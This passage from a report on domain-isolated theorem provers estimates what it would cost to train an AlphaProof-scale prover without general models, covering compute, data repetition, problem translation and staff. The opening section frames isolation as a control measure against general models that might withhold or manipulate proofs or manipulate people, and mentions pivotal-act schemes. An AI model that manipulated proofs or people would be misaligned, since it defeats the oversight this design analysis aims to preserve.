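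For theorem provers, the sceptics have been right so far. An isolated prover would have to compete with both specialised provers built on general models and the general models that many developers now use directly. Even if the missing experiment showed that general text added only a few points, most customers would have little reason to give them up for a safety benefit they might never notice.

Some uses require only a proof of a statement somebody has already written. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky said that if machine-readable proofs alone could save the world, building a prover to produce them "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He thought it might even be possible to build one that learned a vast number of shallow proof patterns through self-play without understanding mathematics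 as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, and warned that skill at mathematics might generalise to other things, including manipulating people.

It is hard to find theorems that matter that much. The post suggests using proofs to make money in fields such as finance and materials science, then paying for an organisation that would monitor dangerous AI research. It also suggests attacking widely used cryptography, which shows that a prover can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it knows nothing about people. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects more ideas, but a commenter found only one of them plausible, and that one would require formal definitions of "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* says alignment research faces the same obstacle, because nobody has mathematically defined the questions that need answers.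 Arbital's discussion of the provability oracle recommends saying exactly how a restricted system would be used, because the concrete plans often turn out to be unsafe or useless.

In more ordinary uses, such as proving that a program meets its specification or proving a technical lemma for a larger formal project, a weaker prover can slow the work but can't make the result less reliable, because the kernel checks every proof. A team could try an isolated prover on each statement first and use a general model only for those it failed to prove. If the isolated prover handled 80% of the statements, the general model would have a fifth as many opportunities to do harm. But the remaining fifth would probably include the hardest and most important theorems, so the team would still depend on the general model where a withheld or manipulated proof could do the most harm.

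## What training from scratch costs in computing and money

At late-2026 prices, repeating AlphaProof's pretraining would cost about $180,000 to $540,000. The proof searches in reinforcement learning probably cost about ten times as much. A team that uses no general models also has to pay for its own practice problems.

### From parameters and tokens to dollars

The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

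C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the network processes, counting repeats, and C is in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. The 6 comes from how training works. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or another 4. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, use this approximation for their own training runs.

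The H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, a plausible figure for a well-run project, the conversion is

H100-hours ≈ C / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ C / (1.42 × 10¹⁸)

Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high, but it applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero. Using that figure by mistake halves the estimated cost. The list of chip speeds that Kripner and Straka use for their comparisons appears to include the higher figure for one version of the H100.

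H100 rental prices vary with the contract. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For on-demand rental, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and a median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out H100s. Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for reserved blocks of time, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Most of these offers fall between $2 and $6 an hour.

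NanoProof provides a check on the method. It has a billion parameters and was pretrained on 10 billion tokens, which should have taken about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kripner and Straka report that pretraining and fine-tuning together took 16.3 hours on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Those chips could have done at most 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, so they would have had to run at roughly 80% of their maximum speed, which is surprisingly high. One of the reported figures may be rough, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

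Reinforcement learning took another 45 hours on four AMD chips, and the final test took 11 hours. The whole run used about 290 chip-hours, which would cost between $300 and $900 at an assumed $1 to $3 per chip-hour for these older chips. At the same rates, HyperTree Proof Search, which used 1,260 A100-days, would cost between $30,000 and $90,000.

### AlphaProof's pretraining

AlphaProof's encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, processed more text than its decoder, which writes the output, so the estimate has to treat them separately. The settings in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues give these totals:

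encoder tokens ≈ 3,000,000 × 4,096 × 1,024 ≈ 12.6 trillion

decoder tokens ≈ 3,000,000 × 4,096 × 256 ≈ 3.1 trillion

The supplement does not give the split of the network's 3 billion parameters between encoder and decoder, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. Each layer has 16 attention heads of size 128, which suggests that the network represents each token by d = 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. In a standard encoder layer, attention takes 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part, which AlphaProof makes six times as wide as d, takes another 12d². Each encoder layer therefore has about 67 million parameters, and the 18 layers have 1.2 billion. A decoder layer needs a second attention block to read the encoder's output, so it has 20d² parameters, and the 24 decoder layers have about 2.0 billion. The sum, 3.2 billion, is close to the reported total, which gives the estimate some support.

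The estimate for pretraining is then

C ≈ 6 × (1.2 × 10⁹ × 12.6 × 10¹² + 2.0 × 10⁹ × 3.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Multiplying all the parameters by all the tokens would give 3.0 × 10²³, which is more than twice as much because most tokens never pass through the decoder.

This comes to about 90,000 H100-hours, or just under four days on 1,000 chips. At the median price of $3.39 an hour, it would cost about $305,000. The calculation assumes that every sequence was full. If many were shorter, the network was trained on less text, but the amount of computing may have been much the same, because chips often process the padding that fills short sequences.

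Kripner and Straka give a much lower figure, 10 TPU-days for AlphaProof's "base training". A TPU is Google's own AI chip, and they list a speed of 918 trillion FLOP per second for the version they believe AlphaProof used. Even at that full speed, the run in the supplement would take over 1,600 TPU-days, so the 10 TPU-days probably refer to something else.

### Reinforcement learning and search

AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run took about 80,000 TPU-days, according to Kripner and Straka's summary of its reported budget. At an assumed $1 to $3 per TPU-hour, the run would have cost between $1.9 million and $5.8 million.

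Very little of this computing went into updating the network's weights. The run had 1 million training steps, a third as many as pretraining, with batches of the same size. If the sequences were no longer than in pretraining, these steps took at most a third as much computing. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, that third would be about 1,400 TPU-days, less than 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest presumably went into searching for the proofs that the network then learned from.

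According to the supplement, AlphaProof searched more on problems it had repeatedly failed to solve. It began with 250 simulations on a new problem, each of which extended the search tree by following a promising branch and trying tactics there. After every failure it allowed 17% more, up to a limit of 16,000. A problem it had failed to solve 27 times therefore got 64 times as much search as a new one. When training during a contest, it started at 125 simulations and doubled the number after each failure, so a problem reached the same limit after seven failures.

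Using the finished prover can also be expensive. Hubert and colleagues report results at budgets per problem ranging from 2 TPU-minutes, which cost at most ten cents, to 500 TPU-days, which cost $12,000 to $36,000. The larger budget raised the success rate on Olympiad algebra from 44.8% to 72.6%. Running 160 problems at that budget would use as many TPU-days as the whole reinforcement learning run.

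Other provers cost less to run, but estimates differ widely. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at about $18 per problem, while Breen and colleagues' prices imply $307, 17 times as much, though the two estimates may assume different numbers of attempts. *Beyond the Library* puts Seed-Prover 1.5 at about $169 per problem. That prover used an average of 240 hours per problem on an H20, a slower Nvidia chip.

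### The limit set by scarce text

A richer team might want a much larger network than AlphaProof's, but a larger network needs more training text. The biggest open collections of mathematical text contain a few hundred billion tokens, and a team that has used them all can only train on the same text again.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its final error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens. They summarise their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as R passes through U tokens:

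equivalent fresh tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

Four passes are worth about 3.7U, nearly as much as one pass over four times the text. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U. The formula overestimates the benefit of very heavy repetition, because some of the study's models got worse midway through training after too many passes.

AlphaProof's training may fall within the range where repetition still helps, although its fifty or so passes seem far beyond it. In a network of its design, usually only the decoder predicts text, while the encoder supplies context. If that was so here, AlphaProof predicted 3.1 trillion tokens from a collection of 300 billion, or about ten passes.

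More recent measurements suggest that the useful number of passes grows with the number of training tokens per parameter and depends very little on the network's size alone. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimate the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

They find that, for a fixed supply of text, extra computing is best spent increasing the network's size and the number of passes together, keeping between 16 and 24 training tokens per parameter. The improvement stops at about the number of passes the formula gives. After that, both a larger network and more passes make the result worse, so the supply of text limits how large a network can usefully be.

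At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 5.5 passes. With 300 billion different tokens, that means 1.65 trillion training tokens and a network of about 82 billion parameters. Since N = D/20 and D = RU, the compute is

C ≈ 6 × (RU)²/20 = 0.3 × (RU)²

which comes to about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to smaller collections, at $2 to $6 per H100-hour.

| Text for pretraining | Different tokens | Parameters | H100-hours | Cost |
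|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs from five proof assistants | 150 million | 41 million | 0.14 | Under $1 |
| The mathematics papers behind HyperTree Proof Search | 6 billion | 1.7 billion | 230 | $460–1,400 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52 billion | 14 billion | 17,000 | $34,000–100,000 |
| A pool of web pages, papers and code | 300 billion | 82 billion | 570,000 | $1.1–3.4 million |

Models trained under the strictest isolation are therefore also the cheapest to pretrain, because there is so little text to train on. A team restricted to formal proofs could train on all the available text in less than ten minutes on one chip. Spending more on pretraining would not help much, so the team would have to spend on generating problems and searching for proofs instead.

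The bottom row is the least certain. Chai and Xiong derived their formula from networks of 23 million to 361 million parameters, and 82 billion is more than 200 times the largest of these. Large collections may also remain useful for more passes than the formula suggests. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches that conclusion from a theoretical analysis of a much simpler kind of model and from experiments on language models. Doubling the passes from 5.5 to 11 would quadruple the cost, to between $4.6 million and $14 million, because compute grows with the square of R.

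Mathematical text might also stop being useful after fewer repetitions than general text. Chai and Xiong found that repetition does more damage when the text is more predictable, and formal proofs are full of stock phrases. They also found that a network does worse when it goes through one part of the collection several times before moving to the next than when the repeats are spread out.

Changing the training task may help a model learn more from the same text. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a passage, whereas an ordinary one learns to predict only the next token. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion models learn substantially more from each token when text is scarce. Diffusion already works for provers, at least for fine-tuning. *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter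 diffusion prover that performs comparably to early provers trained by reinforcement learning.

The best network size for pretraining is probably too large for a prover, since every search runs the network thousands of times. An 82-billion-parameter network needs about 26 times as much computing per token as AlphaProof's. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning would cost between $50 million and $150 million. The larger network might need fewer attempts, but probably not few enough to offset the extra computing per token.

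A smaller network trained on more text per parameter is a better compromise. With 8 billion parameters and eight passes through 300 billion tokens, pretraining would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the estimate for AlphaProof. At 300 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's half-value point is about ten passes, so eight passes are not excessive.

### Compared with general models and fine-tuning

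Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a general model of the same name that the company trained from scratch. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, followed by 3.55 trillion more with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. The estimate for both stages is

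C ≈ 6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ × 33.55 × 10¹² ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 54 times AlphaProof's pretraining. It would take 4.9 million H100-hours and cost between $10 million and $29 million, although Microsoft used about 8,000 newer, faster chips. Even if someone paid for that much training, an isolated team could not make good use of it, because the team would have to go through a 300-billion-token collection 112 times to reach the same number of tokens.

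Microsoft's model is also somewhat encouraging for a team that must train its prover to reason without a general model as a teacher. The company used no text written by language models in pretraining and showed the model no examples of another model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model still scored 97.0% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, though it had trillions of tokens of general text to start from.

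Fine-tuning is cheap because someone else has paid for the pretraining. Kripner and Straka estimate that Alibaba's pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost between $1.1 million and $3.2 million at current rental prices. Turning a model of the same size and family into a Lean prover took 96 H100-hours in *Diffusion-Proof*, which would cost between $190 and $580. A small round of reinforcement learning on an existing prover can cost even less. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports that one took 21 to 23 hours on four A6000 workstation GPUs.

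The data for fine-tuning can cost much more than the fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues ran the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 48 chips for about 20 days to write training material for daVinci-Prover. They estimate that renting the chips would cost $122,000 to $146,000, including failed attempts and idle time. By the formula, training a 9-billion-parameter model on their 33.7 billion tokens of extra theorem-proving text would cost less than $8,000. A team building a domain-isolated prover would lose some of that isolation by training it on reasoning written by a general model.

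Someone who only wants proofs can avoid training a model. In *OEIS Open* (2026), general models tried to settle 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. Each success cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, cost roughly $10 per success on the same set.

Those averages seem to leave out the money spent on failures. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures at an average of $10. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the true cost of a success would be

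(0.30 × $10 + 0.70 × $50) / 0.30 ≈ $127

Larger jobs cost more. *Beyond the Library* reports two runs in which Claude Code formalised research-level mathematics. The runs would have cost about $440 and $2,480 at list prices, and the longer one took 219.5 hours.

### Practice problems without a general model

The formula 6ND covers only training on existing text. AlphaProof's practice problems were 80 million formal statements translated by Gemini. According to Kripner and Straka, the translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning run. That is about 1.8 TPU-minutes, or 3 to 9 cents, per statement.

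Paying people to formalise problems would cost far more. If each problem took a mathematician an hour, at $50 an hour, a collection the size of NanoProof's, with about 97,000 statements, would cost nearly $5 million, and one the size of AlphaProof's would cost $4 billion. Mathlib contains more than 255,000 formal proofs, and the statements they prove are free to use, but there are only about 0.3% as many of them as AlphaProof used.

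A program can also generate statements from axioms or by altering existing theorems. This takes little computing, but outside plane geometry such systems have so far produced mostly dull theorems. The remaining option is to train a separate translator from scratch. It would need to read mathematical English, but a script could clean its output before it reaches the prover. Pretraining the translator might cost about as much as pretraining the prover. It is very uncertain whether a translator of this size would be good enough, since Google DeepMind built its translator from a far larger general model.

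### Cleaning, failed runs and staff

A script can clean formal files for almost nothing, but cleaning web pages with a language model is more expensive. Running a model without updating its weights takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter cleaning model would therefore need an estimated 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to read 133 billion tokens and write about as many. Generating text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. At 10% to 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the work would cost between $10,000 and $125,000. Nvidia has published the cleaned text, so other teams can avoid this expense if they accept text that a general model has processed.

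Published budgets often cover only the run that worked. Kripner and Straka count one final run of NanoProof and omit their preliminary experiments, although they repeated the reinforcement learning three times. Large developers also train many smaller models before the main one. Microsoft tests each proposed change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. Training the six smallest models on its ladder once, at 100 tokens per parameter, would take about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the main run, but a company may test dozens of changes.

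Staff can cost more than pretraining. Two people wrote the NanoProof paper, and 39 wrote the AlphaProof paper. A team of ten would cost $4 million to $10 million over two years if each person costs $200,000 to $500,000 a year.

The table adds up the costs of an isolated prover on AlphaProof's scale, including a translator that does not start from a general model. The assumed cost of experiments and failed runs is 50% to 100% of the combined cost of all the successful runs.

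| Item | Low estimate ($ millions) | High estimate ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the prover | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Pretraining the translator | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Translating 80 million problems | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2.3 | 14.0 |
| Staff | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 38.0 |

The total excludes the cost of the substantial CPU time needed to run Lean and the cost of solving problems once the prover is finished. At $127 per success, the low estimate would cover the cost of using a general model to settle about 87,000 conjectures like those in *OEIS Open*.

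The assumptions about pretraining hardly affect the total. If the chips ran at only 20% of their maximum speed, pretraining would cost twice as much, but the total would rise by less than 10% even in the high estimate. The size of the network matters much more because a larger network makes every search more expensive. With an 8-billion-parameter network and the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning would cost between $5 million and $14 million, about 2.5 times as much as with AlphaProof's network. The price of a TPU-hour is another large source of uncertainty because it affects the cost of both reinforcement learning and translation.

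A team could save the most on practice problems. If it used only Mathlib's statements and problems generated by a program, it would need no translator, and the total would fall to between $7 million and $23 million. No published system has reached AlphaProof's level that way, so the resulting prover might be much weaker.
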